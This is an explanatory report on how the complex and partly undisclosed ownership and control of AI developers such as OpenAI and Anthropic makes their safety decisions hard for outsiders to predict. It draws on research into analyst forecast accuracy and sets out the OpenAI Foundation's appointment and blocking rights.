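# How opaque ownership and control of AI developers hinders outside risk assessment

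## What does an outsider need to know about who controls an AI developer?

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI division. Researchers and regulators call them frontier AI developers. Their owners include founders, employees, venture capital funds, cloud-computing companies and, in OpenAI's case, a nonprofit foundation. Owning a large share of such a company does not always give the owner control over it, and OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately separated ownership from control. This makes it harder for outsiders to predict what a developer will do when one of its models looks dangerous.

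### Safety decisions and the people who try to predict them

A safety decision is a developer's choice to release, delay, restrict or pause a model, to change a safety commitment, or to grant or refuse access to outsiders. Developers made decisions of nearly all these kinds in 2026. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, recounts that in February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, and dropped a promise to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. In April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, the first model it had publicly judged too risky for general release (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). OpenAI announced in August that it had paused training for two weeks. Under a rule that came with the announcement,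 monitoring software should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must stop the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Fortune, 2026).

Decisions about access can be just as hard to predict. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In November the company opened a pilot with four organisations that test or study AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot looked much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

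Many of these choices come well before a public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, so a company can keep a model from the public while its own staff use it every day. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* addresses an even earlier stage, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues.

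An outside assessor is anyone who judges a developer's risk without authority inside it. A regulator has to decide how far to rely on a company's own account of its safeguards. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, but the regulator must forecast alone whether the company would keep to those practices with a rival about to launch. An insurer would need the same forecast to set a premium. An evaluator who tests models wants to know whether a bad result would change anything. Rating projects reduce these questions to scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 90% for its management-level risk committee, 75% for its go/no-go protocol and 0% for naming someone responsible for each key risk.

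Investors and customers both care who controls an AI developer. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a note for the data firm PitchBook, scored the company in June, before its prospectus was public. Governance made up a fifth of the total score. Its provisional score was 8.0 out of 10, but Rolfes expected it could land anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5 once the prospectus appeared, the widest range of any component. Time reported that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend asking whether the same could happen at Anthropic.

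### Where the power comes from

In a company with one class of shares, someone who owns 30% of them gets 30% of the profits and casts 30% of the votes. A company with multiple classes issues some shares with many votes and others with few or none, so founders can sell most of the claims on its profits or sale value (cash-flow rights) and still keep control. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) cites a sample of such companies in which insiders held a median of 56.9% of the votes and only 24% of the cash-flow rights. An owner's control wedge is its share of voting rights minus its share of cash-flow rights, or about 33 percentage points in this case.

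An appointment right is the power to elect or remove directors, and it need not be proportional to its holder's votes or economic stake. Amit and Villalonga (2008) found that founding families at large American companies often gain extra control by holding more board seats than their votes would explain. A party with no economic stake can also hold an appointment right. A blocking right is narrower because it lets its holder stop a decision but not make one. For example, a safety committee with a blocking right may be able to halt a launch but not order one.

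Someone who holds one of these rights may still not get what they want. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which depends on who has the information. In AI, real authority also depends on who can withdraw something the company cannot do without. Gad Weiss, a scholar at New York University, points out in a piece for the European Corporate Governance Institute that investors, founders and big technology companies supply the money, talent and computing power, and may have considerable influence whatever their formal rights.

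OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman and used it in 2023. But employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and computing supplier, and Altman was back within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers like these, who hold a stake in future profits and can also severely damage the company by leaving.

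A supply contract can give a supplier leverage over an AI developer, at least on paper. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Rolfes estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Governments also have leverage that a share register doesn't show. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was still considering an order that could make developers share new models with regulators before release.

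### The corporate forms

Several unusual legal structures recur among AI developers. One is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which contains most of the relevant law, lets stockholders sue to enforce this balance but not the public. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

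A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a for-profit company, and OpenAI is the leading example. The charity's directors have a legal duty to serve its stated purpose, and typically only those directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

A capped-profit company limits what investors can earn. Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI set the limit at up to 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The cap was meant to weaken the profit motive. Weiss doubts that it does, because a cap barely affects a technology company that invests for strategic reasons, and because owners who gain less from the company's long-run value have less reason to support costly precautions that would protect it.

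Anthropic has a trust that holds a special class of shares, which carry little power beyond electing directors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) use the term "mission guardians" for the people such structures empower. Investors do not choose these guardians, but the guardians can override investors for the sake of the company's mission. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined mission guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission, and two of them are Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

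### Who can delay a release? An invented case

An imaginary developer has seven directors. A trust with no equity appoints four of them. The founders own 10% of the equity but hold 50.1% of the votes, so they elect the other three. One founder is chief executive. A cloud provider owns 25% of the equity, has no votes, and supplies the computers. Many smaller investors and employees hold the remaining 65% of the equity and 49.9% of the votes. A new model is ready, and some of the safety staff want to hold it back.

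| Measure of control | Who comes out on top | What that party can do about the release |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow rights | Cloud provider, the largest single owner | Complain or sell its shares |
| Voting rights | Founders | Elect three directors, who lose 4–3 if the trust's four vote together |
| Appointment rights | Trust | Replace its directors until a majority favours delay |
| Supply contract | Cloud provider | Withhold computers, if the contract allows |
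| Daily management | Chief executive | Move the date, unless the board steps in |
| Ability to leave | Key engineers | Refuse the work or resign |

The control wedge, the usual yardstick in corporate finance, is a poor measure of control here. It is a holder's share of votes minus its share of equity, which comes to plus 40.1 points for the founders and minus 25 for the cloud provider. It is zero for the trust, which has neither equity nor ordinary votes but appoints the majority of the board.

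The answer also depends on how long the delay lasts. Almost anyone in the table could delay a launch for a week. To keep the model off the market for a year against the founders' wishes, the trust would need four directors who stay firm, engineers who don't quit, and a cloud provider that keeps supplying a company with less to sell. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes timing in its definition of control, which requires that identifiable people be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping can still change the outcome.

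Knowing that the founders have the votes reveals little about how they would use them. Bebchuk and colleagues worked out why a small stake makes a controller harder to read. Let *a* be the controller's fraction of the cash flow, and suppose one option gives the controller a private benefit worth *B* more than the alternative does. The controller will choose that option even if the alternative is worth more in total, as long as the difference is less than *B* × (1 − *a*)/*a*. For a controller with half the equity, the multiplier is 1. For these founders, with a tenth, it is 9. The original worry was self-dealing, but a founder's private benefit could equally be the glory of launching first or relief at not having launched something frightening, so the formula is consistent with either a reckless release or a costly delay.

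The case is more realistic than it looks. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic's trust can appoint four of seven directors, while its founders keep 50.1% of the general vote. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that leaves a decision like this one to the board.

### Complexity, opacity and discretion

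People tend to call all of this "opaque", which runs together three problems that have different cures.

Complexity means many layers or classes of rights, even if every one of them is public. In a pyramid, a controller owns half of a company that owns half of a second company that owns half of a third, and so controls the third with a claim to 12.5% of its cash flow. Cross-holdings are harder to work out. If a family owns 10% of each of two companies, and each company owns 41% of the other, the family directs 51% of the votes in both, but its share of the cash flow is 10/59, or about 17%, by Bebchuk and colleagues' formula. The typical error is to stop at the most visible number, such as the 10% here, and two competent assessors may stop at different ones. Someone has to do the calculations and publish a plain account of who can overrule whom, because more documents will not fix this problem.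 A researcher writing as jeanne-s (2026) attempted roughly this for OpenAI and Anthropic, using only public information.

Control is opaque when rights or terms exist but are not public. Fried and Reiter note that, as of May 2026, Anthropic had not published the full details of the mechanism that lets a supermajority of stockholders remove its guardians. Suppose the invented company has a similar clause that requires 80%. If that means 80% of the votes, the founders can protect the trust on their own and the cloud provider is irrelevant. If it means 80% of the equity, the cloud provider can protect the trust on its own and the founders cannot. An outsider who has not seen the clause does not know whose goodwill the trust depends on. An honest forecaster widens the range, as Rolfes did, instead of assuming whatever terms are normal elsewhere. Disclosure would solve the problem, but the law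 requires fairly little of it. A Delaware public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders on its public benefit every two years, but it must report to the public only if its own charter or bylaws require that.

Discretion is the choice that public rules leave to whoever decides. Under the Delaware Code, a director's balancing decision stands if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Either releasing or shelving a risky model could pass that test. A Delaware court widened this discretion in July 2026, when it held that judges could not review a public benefit corporation's sale under the standard that centres on getting the highest price, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explained. Overconfident assessors typically read that directors *may* put safety first and predict that they *will*. Publishing the ownership terms in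 full does not correct this error. A record of how the same people decided before would help, as would a rule that removes the choice in advance, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit on unexplained alarms. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to name the person responsible for each decision and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop.

### The claim and its rival

The claim to test is that outsiders predict an AI developer's safety decisions less accurately when its ownership and control are unclear. The main competing view is that these decisions depend on leaders and competition, whatever the structure, so an assessor would learn little about them from untangling the share classes.

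There is a good case that commercial pressure shapes a developer's behaviour whatever its ownership structure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that a slide towards profit may be inevitable even at companies designed to resist it, because the pressure comes from employees and suppliers as much as from shareholders. Fried and Reiter add that if one guarded company gives up a profitable opportunity, unguarded competitors will rush to take it. In September 2026 the leaders of the largest developers said publicly that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have quite different structures, but by August both were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing other launches, though neither was stopping (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

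But Fried and Reiter also give the best reason to doubt it. While most critics expect mission guardians to do too little, Fried and Reiter argue that they can also do too much, and cite the attempt to remove Altman, which nearly destroyed OpenAI. A forecaster who watched only the competition would hardly have expected a leading developer's board to dismiss its chief executive. Structure may therefore matter a great deal in a crisis, even if it matters very little the rest of the time.

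The two views differ on whether better information about control would improve forecasts. If the claim is right, forecasters who see the full terms should do better than those who do not, and developers whose control is unclear should surprise outsiders more often. On the rival view, a forecaster who knows the leaders' past conduct and the competitors' launch dates should do just as well without reading the charter. There are so few companies of this kind that even a clear pattern among them would be weak evidence.

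## Does complicated ownership make outside forecasts less accurate?

The closest thing to a test is the record of stock analysts' earnings forecasts, which cover thousands of companies with many kinds of owners and can be checked against the earnings each company later reports. If complicated ownership makes a company harder to understand, analysts' forecasts of its earnings should be less accurate. Several researchers have found this pattern, but others have found no difference, and in some cases forecasts were more accurate for companies whose ownership might have been expected to confuse analysts.

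### How researchers score a forecast

An analyst predicts a company's earnings per share, which is its profit for the year divided by the number of shares. Once the company has reported, researchers take the gap between the forecast and the actual figure, ignore its sign, and divide it by the share price:

error = |forecast − actual| ÷ share price × 100%

If an analyst forecasts earnings of $2.00 a share, the company earns $1.80 and a share costs $20, the error is the $0.20 gap divided by the share price, or 1%. That would be a fairly large error. *Ownership Structure and Analysts' Earnings Forecasts* (Taylor, 2007) found a median error of 0.467% across 11,659 forecasts for 532 British companies.

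Taylor points out that dividing the forecast error by earnings instead of share price produces extreme values when earnings are close to zero. A company that earned $0.02 after a forecast of $0.22 would have an error of 1,000%, although the 20-cent miss is only 1% of a $20 share. But dividing by price can make a company look harder to forecast than it is. If investors distrust its ownership and pay only $16 for the share, the same 20-cent miss becomes 1.25%.

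Studies often report two other measures alongside forecast error. Bias keeps the sign of the error, so it shows whether analysts were too optimistic. Dispersion is the spread of forecasts for one company, and it is weaker evidence because analysts can agree and still be wrong.

Researchers then estimate how the error changes with ownership, holding constant other factors such as the company's size and the volatility of its earnings. They divide each estimate by its standard error to get a t-statistic. A t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 would be unusual if ownership made no difference.

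### Pyramids and extra votes

Liu (2016), in *Ownership structure and analysts’ forecast properties*, counted the layers in the ownership pyramids of 553 Chinese listed companies between 2008 and 2012. The typical pyramid had three layers and the tallest had seven. Each extra layer was associated with an increase in analysts' forecast error of 0.145% of the share price, or about 3 cents of earnings per share for a $20 stock. Liu's explanation is that information has to pass through managers at every level, some of whom have reasons to withhold it.

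The evidence for this is weak. The t-statistic was −1.80, and chance alone would produce a value that extreme about 7% of the time. When Liu used a different database with 1,207 companies, the estimate fell to 0.021 points, a seventh of the original, with a similar t-statistic. The number of layers had no detectable effect on dispersion. Pyramids probably make forecasts a little worse, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

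The evidence linking insiders' extra votes to less accurate forecasts is stronger. *Insider Ownership and Financial Analysts' Information Environment* (Forst, Hettler and Barniv, 2016) uses hand-collected ownership data from 2000 to 2012 for 356 American companies with more than one class of shares. Insiders at these companies had a median of 59.5% of the voting rights and 20.8% of the cash-flow rights. The paper measures voting rights by the proportion of board seats that insiders could fill, which is closer to real control than a count of votes. Analysts made less accurate forecasts (t = −3.39) and disagreed more where insiders' voting rights were a larger multiple of their cash-flow rights.

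Forst and colleagues also tested the two rights separately. Accuracy fell as insiders' voting rights rose (t = −2.45) and improved as their cash-flow rights rose (t = 3.55). In a company with one class of shares, the two rise together, so their effects can cancel out. Forst and colleagues think this is why earlier researchers found no link between insider ownership and accuracy. When the imbalance at a company grew, forecasts for it became less accurate, and this was clearer in the following year than in the same year. *Managerial control divergence and analysts' information precision* reports a similar pattern, but it also covers American companies with several share classes, so it adds less independent support than a study from another country would.

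In *Analysts' forecast properties, concentrated ownership and legal institutions*, Haw, Ho and colleagues (2010) found that the control wedge had no measurable effect on analysts' forecasts on average across 22 economies. They found harm only in a small set of countries with weak legal institutions, and they call even that effect "rather weak". They conclude that concentrated control does not always stop analysts from finding information for themselves.

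The difference between the two results makes it very hard to state a general rule. Forst and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on a country's laws, but this explanation is weak. American investors have strong legal protection, so on Haw and colleagues' pattern the effect should have been absent there. A better explanation, which Forst and colleagues also suggest, is that the studies measured different groups' control. Haw and colleagues counted the excess control of whoever was in charge, including states, banks and other corporations, while Forst and colleagues counted only insiders, who have far more say over what analysts are told. If this explanation is right, extra votes harm forecasts most when they are held by someone who also controls the flow of information, such as a founder who runs the company.

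### Different owners, different results

Taylor's British study addressed the simpler question of whether it matters who holds the shares. It compared forecasts by the same analyst for the same company in different years between 1996 and 2001, so a company that is always hard to predict does not distort the result. Forecast errors shrank as board insiders' combined stake rose to 18%, and grew as it rose further. Wang and Yu, in *Insider Ownership and Analyst Forecast Properties*, found the same general pattern. The usual explanation is that a moderate stake gives managers the same interests as other shareholders, while a large one makes them very hard to remove and so less inclined to explain themselves.

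The 18% figure is less reliable than it looks. Taylor reports slopes of −11.45 and +14.73. If these are the linear and squared terms of a single curve, its lowest point is near 39%. Insiders in the sample held only 3.1% on average, so probably few companies had insider ownership near 18% or 39%.

Forecasts can also be more accurate for companies with a large controlling owner. *Family Firms and Financial Analyst Activity* covers every non-financial company on the Swiss exchange from 2003 to 2013. Family firms were followed by fewer analysts than other firms, but the forecasts for them were more accurate.

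Results for institutional investors, such as pension and investment funds, are mixed. Taylor found that more institutional ownership went with larger forecast errors, while Liu found no effect. Huang and Wright (2015) studied 1,298 companies from 2004 to 2011 in *Analyst earnings forecast under complex corporate ownership in China* and found that institutional holdings improved forecasts. Liu attributes the lack of effect to Chinese institutions trading for quick gains and rarely monitoring managers, but that would not explain why Huang and Wright found a benefit in the same country and partly the same years.

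They also disagree about state ownership. Huang and Wright found that forecasts were more over-optimistic and less accurate where the state held more shares. Liu found that accuracy rises with the state's stake up to 45% and then falls, and therefore recommends that the state hold no more than that. In Liu's formula, a stake of *s* percent changes accuracy by 0.054*s* − 0.0006*s*², which peaks at *s* = 0.054 ÷ (2 × 0.0006) = 45. But at 78%, the largest state holding in the sample, the formula still predicts smaller errors than with no state ownership. It also implies that a 45% stake improves accuracy by 1.2 points, nearly twice the average error in the sample, so it would be unwise to take the formula literally.

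China's split-share reform allowed previously untradable shares in former state companies to be traded. *The Information Environment in China* reports that as the state gave up its holdings, more analysts entered the market and their forecasts became more accurate. But the government had also imposed extra financial monitoring on these companies, and the improvement may be due as much to that as to the change of owner, so the reform doesn't settle whether complicated ownership makes forecasts less accurate.

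### Analysts with connections

Ownership can also link a company to the people who forecast its earnings. *Common Ownership and Analyst Forecasts* (Cheng, Luo and Zhang, 2021) studied cases in which one investor held at least 5% of both a company and the brokerage that employed an analyst covering it. It used 321,905 forecasts from 1990 to 2019 and compared analysts who covered the same company in the same year, so that differences between companies would not affect the results. The connected analysts were more accurate than the others (t = 2.87) and no more optimistic.

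Cheng and colleagues then studied mergers between financial institutions. If one institution owned part of the analyst's brokerage and the other owned part of the company, the merger created a connection that neither the analyst nor the company had chosen. Forecasts became more accurate after these mergers, and their bias did not change. The result also held when they divided the error by assets per share instead of the share price, which addresses the concern about depressed prices.

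The advantage seems to come from access. Connected analysts were more likely to get to ask a question on the company's earnings calls. They gained most where the company's operations were complex, its earnings figures were of poor quality, or its managers published no forecasts of their own. A US rule against selective disclosure, adopted in 2000, did not reduce the advantage.

This contrary evidence is limited to analysts who had the connection. Shared owners improved their forecasts, but the company may have remained just as hard for everyone else to assess. Connections can also be harmful, and Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which common ownership adversely affected the credit ratings issued by Moody's.

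Political connections can also leave analysts with less information. Li, Hung and Kim (2018), in *Political connections and voluntary disclosure*, found that politically connected companies around the world publish fewer earnings forecasts. In China, according to *Do analysts with close ties improve the firms information environment*, companies covered by a larger number of well-connected analysts had more accurate average forecasts. Even the unconnected analysts did better, presumably because they learned from the others' published forecasts. This spillover was stronger at politically connected companies. A well-informed outsider who publishes forecasts may therefore make up for some of what a company doesn't disclose.

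### How much ownership matters

Statistical significance doesn't show whether an effect is large enough to matter. The table converts some of the estimates into cents on a $20 share and compares them with two differences unrelated to ownership.

| Difference | Source | Change in error (percentage points) | On a $20 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more pyramid layer, 553 companies | Liu | +0.145 | +2.9 cents |
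| One more pyramid layer, 1,207 companies | Liu | +0.021 | +0.4 cents |
| Institutional ownership 10 points higher | Taylor | +0.084 | +1.7 cents |
| Insider ownership 10 points higher, straight-line estimate | Taylor | −0.275 | −5.5 cents |
| Median forecast in 2001 instead of 1996 | Taylor | +0.189 | +3.8 cents |
| Average forecast made over 240 trading days ahead instead of under 30 | Taylor | +0.908 | +18.2 cents |

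The last two rows are raw comparisons, and the Chinese and British studies took share prices at different points in the year, so only the rough sizes of the effects can be compared. Even so, how far ahead an analyst was forecasting affected accuracy much more than any of the ownership differences did. The onset of a recession in 2001 had about as large an effect as an extra layer in an ownership pyramid does on Liu's higher estimate.

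### Does ownership cause the errors?

Companies with complicated ownership differ from others in other ways that could make their earnings hard to predict. Forst and colleagues found that media companies and companies named after a person were more likely to go public with two share classes. If media companies' earnings are unusually erratic, a researcher who didn't control for industry would wrongly attribute the resulting forecast errors to the share classes.

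Forst and colleagues compared companies within industries, adjusted for the kinds of company that choose two classes of shares, and repeated the analysis with each company measured against its own past. They also replaced insiders' actual rights with values predicted from traits such as the company's age and the proportion of its assets that are intangible. That test is less reassuring, because those traits could themselves affect how hard earnings are to forecast. Liu tried to rule out reverse causation by using the previous year's ownership instead of the current year's. But ownership changes slowly, so whatever distorts one year's figure probably distorts the previous year's too.

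Analysts also choose which companies to cover, which can bias measured accuracy in either direction. *The Effect of Internal and External Corporate Governance on Dual Class Firms* (2016) compares 736 American companies that have two share classes with 7,027 that have one, and reports that fewer analysts follow the companies with two. If the best analysts avoid confusing companies, the remaining forecasts will be less accurate for reasons that have little to do with the information available. But if only analysts with good sources stay, their forecasts will make these companies look easier to forecast than they are. The Swiss family firms, with few analysts and accurate forecasts, may be an example of this second effect.

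The most opaque companies may be missing from the data. Liu left out companies with fewer than three forecasts, and the main sample covered only about a quarter of Chinese listed companies. Taylor kept only analysts who had followed a company for at least three years. A statistical check showed no sign that this had biased the British results, but no check can recover forecasts that analysts decided not to make.

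### What happened when companies had to disclose more

Disclosure rules offer a better test of cause, because a company does not choose when a new rule applies to it. In the 1990s the US securities regulator moved companies onto EDGAR, its free online system for company filings, in randomly assigned groups. After a company joined, analysts' forecasts for it became more accurate and less optimistic, although analysts covered fewer companies. This is good evidence that easier access to information improves forecasts, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from information about owners, because EDGAR made entire filings available at once.

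More information can also make forecasts worse. When China required listed companies to disclose their research and development, analysts' forecasts became less accurate and more dispersed. Analysts' ability and the level of detail both contributed, which suggests that some analysts could not use technical material well. The benefits of a rule may also fade. *Did analyst forecast accuracy and dispersion improve after 2002* covers American forecasts from 1993 to 2013 and reports a short-lived improvement after the new regulations of the early 2000s, followed by a significant decline. It attributes the decline mostly to the quality of financial reports.

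None of these reforms was specifically about ownership, but over the past decade many governments have adopted rules that make companies name the people who ultimately own them. In *From reform to results*, Open Ownership, an organisation that works on such rules, introduces a new programme to measure their impact, which suggests that evidence on the results is still at an early stage.

### From earnings to safety decisions

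All of these researchers studied companies with traded shares, and none measured the accuracy of predictions about safety decisions. Forst and colleagues aimed to include nearly every non-financial American company with several share classes, so their sample probably includes Google, but they examined only earnings forecasts. Liu warns that the Chinese results do not extend even to unlisted Chinese companies. Applying these findings to AI developers is an argument by analogy, and the analogy is much stronger in some respects than in others.

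The argument about incentives to inform applies fairly well to AI developers. Managers whom nobody can remove have less reason to keep outsiders informed, whether about next year's profit or a worrying test result. Forst and colleagues discuss a counterargument. Some researchers have found that entrenched insiders manipulate their earnings figures less because they have less need to please the market. A founder with secure control of an AI developer might likewise feel less pressure to make its safety record look better than it is. Outsiders would then get less information, but it would be less distorted.

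Who controls a company probably matters more for its safety decisions than for its earnings. Profit is the sum of many sales and costs and would often be much the same if a different person held the votes, whereas withholding a model is a single decision made by a handful of people. This is the best reason to think that the stock market studies understate the problem at AI developers, although those studies provide no data for or against it.

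The analogy is weakest on secrecy. Forst and colleagues took their ownership data from public filings, and Liu took it from published annual reports, so any analyst could have looked up the same figures. The studies therefore concern complexity, and the incentives that arise when owners' voting power doesn't match their financial stake, rather than opacity. If the results do apply to AI developers, they suggest that a developer could publish every clause of its ownership agreements and still be harder to predict than a company with simpler ownership.

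Haw and colleagues' finding about legal institutions is hard to apply to AI developers. Most leading developers are American, and the laws that protect American investors mainly force companies to report on their finances. The finding therefore suggests that unusual control should do little harm to financial forecasts about these developers. The duty to report on safety is newer and narrower, so an outsider forecasting safety may be closer to the position of an analyst in a country with weak institutions.

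Cheng and colleagues' work on connected analysts may be the most useful for AI, because it suggests that access can make up for the difficulty of understanding a company. OpenAI's outside evaluators are in a similar position, although their access comes from an agreement with the company rather than a shared shareholder. The Moody's result is a reason to check whether such access also makes evaluators more lenient. Evaluators also have a selection problem, because they learn the most about developers that let them in, just as analysts concentrate on companies they can follow.

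An analyst forecasts a number, finds out the actual figure on a known date, and can learn from the error. People who predict safety decisions often say only that a company is "likely" to do something, and never find out how accurate they were. They could instead give a probability, such as a 70% chance that a developer will delay a model beyond a certain date. The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a delay and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the delay happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

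A forecast can be scored only if someone observes the outcome. A company can postpone a launch it never announced, or use a model internally for months, and a forecaster who correctly predicted the delay would get no credit.

A direct test would give two randomly chosen groups of forecasters the same history of a developer's decisions and its competitors' launches, and give only one group the full terms of ownership and control.

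The difficulty is getting enough independent forecasts. Suppose the group with the terms would be right 70% of the time and the other group 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 350 independent forecasts. A hundred people's predictions about the same launch are not a hundred independent forecasts, because they will mostly be right or wrong together. Taylor studied 532 companies, and Forst and colleagues studied 356, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and each makes only a few major safety decisions a year. A workable test would have to include many smaller decisions, such as whether a promised safety report appears on time. Its results would apply to the rare decision to hold back a dangerous model only if the same factors explain both kinds of decision.

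## Who can overrule whom at OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, can formally overrule everyone else at OpenAI. It chooses the directors of the company that builds the models, and a committee of its board can stop a release. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the contract that sets out the committee's power is not public. Outside assessors can therefore find out who has final authority but still have little idea when they would use it.

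### From charity to capped profit

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a "non-stock corporation", which has no shareholders, according to the certificate it filed with California's charity regulator (OpenAI, 2017). Its stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) "benefits all of humanity", as quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring. Nobody could buy control of the charity, and its directors chose their own successors.

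OpenAI needed a great deal of money for computers but, as a charity, could not sell shares, so in 2019 it set up a capped-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and was entitled to whatever remained after investors reached their caps. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment.

OpenAI said at the time that it expected later investors to have lower caps, but it never published a full list of them. Outsiders who didn't know an investor's cap could not tell how much the nonprofit stood to gain from the company's success. Suppose a later investor put in $1 billion and its share of the profits came to $50 billion. If the cap were 100 times the investment, the nonprofit would get nothing from that share, but if it were 20 times, the nonprofit would get $30 billion.

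The cap was only one of the restraints on the subsidiary. Its operating agreement also gave its directors a primary duty to the charitable mission, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in a letter about the restructuring.

By late 2024 investors were pushing OpenAI to remove the cap on profits. Their $6.6 billion investment would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional business with uncapped profits, according to The Fletcher School. OpenAI's first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. OpenAI changed the plan after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed it to do so, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was complying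 fully with its legal obligations and would continue to do so.

The restructuring took effect in October 2025. It removed the profit caps, renamed the charity the OpenAI Foundation, and turned the business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

### The Foundation's rights

The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake that Not For Private Gain (2026) valued in September at close to $200 billion. The stake carries ordinary cash-flow rights, which give the Foundation a financial reason to dislike delays in releasing models. If holding back a model cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper.

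The OpenAI Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the company's directors. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board. Both belong to a coalition that has asked the US securities regulator to make OpenAI disclose more about its governance. If anything, selling would leave the Foundation freer to halt a release, because it would have less to lose, but an assessor who looked only at the size of the stake would expect the sale to make the Foundation less able to do so.

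Class N also gives the Foundation blocking rights, so the company needs its written approval to change the company's stated mission, sell material assets, or create most kinds of new shares that could vote on directors. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these terms. It is the agreement with OpenAI under which Bonta chose not to oppose the restructuring.

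The power to remove directors is less clear-cut. Under the memorandum, the Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint company directors but only "the power" to remove them, and Delaware's announcement has the same difference in wording. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* missed this difference and reported that the Foundation has the sole power to do both. The wording leaves open the possibility that other shareholders can remove directors too, but this right would be of limited use to them because the Foundation would choose the replacement. Investors also cannot dismiss the Foundation's own directors, whom Fried and Reiter therefore call "fully insulated".

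Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, became harder in 2025, when the requirement rose from a simple majority of the nonprofit's board to two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, revealed the change, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Nine people, including Altman, sit on both boards. If they make up the whole company board, dismissing him would take six of the other eight votes, so any three directors could block it.

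The Foundation could get around this by replacing the company directors who refused to act. It has 11 directors, two of whom do not sit on the company's board. If it decides by simple majority, those two would need the support of only four directors who sit on both boards, fewer than a direct vote requires.

### Safety decisions have their own rule

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against other interests, but on "safety and security issues" OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Jennings and Bonta insisted on this. OpenAI's original proposal would at best have let directors weigh the mission against profit, according to Not For Private Gain.

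The rule is strict, but it applies only once someone decides that an issue concerns safety. Halting a dangerous model clearly concerns safety, cutting a month from testing probably does, and signing a Pentagon contract might. Bracy notes that the company's articles of incorporation do not define "safety". Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the term either.

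Even on a clear safety issue, directors who consider only the mission have plenty of discretion. One could vote to shelve a risky model because it might hurt people, while another could vote to release it because it might cure diseases, or because a less careful competitor would otherwise release one first.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require changes "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

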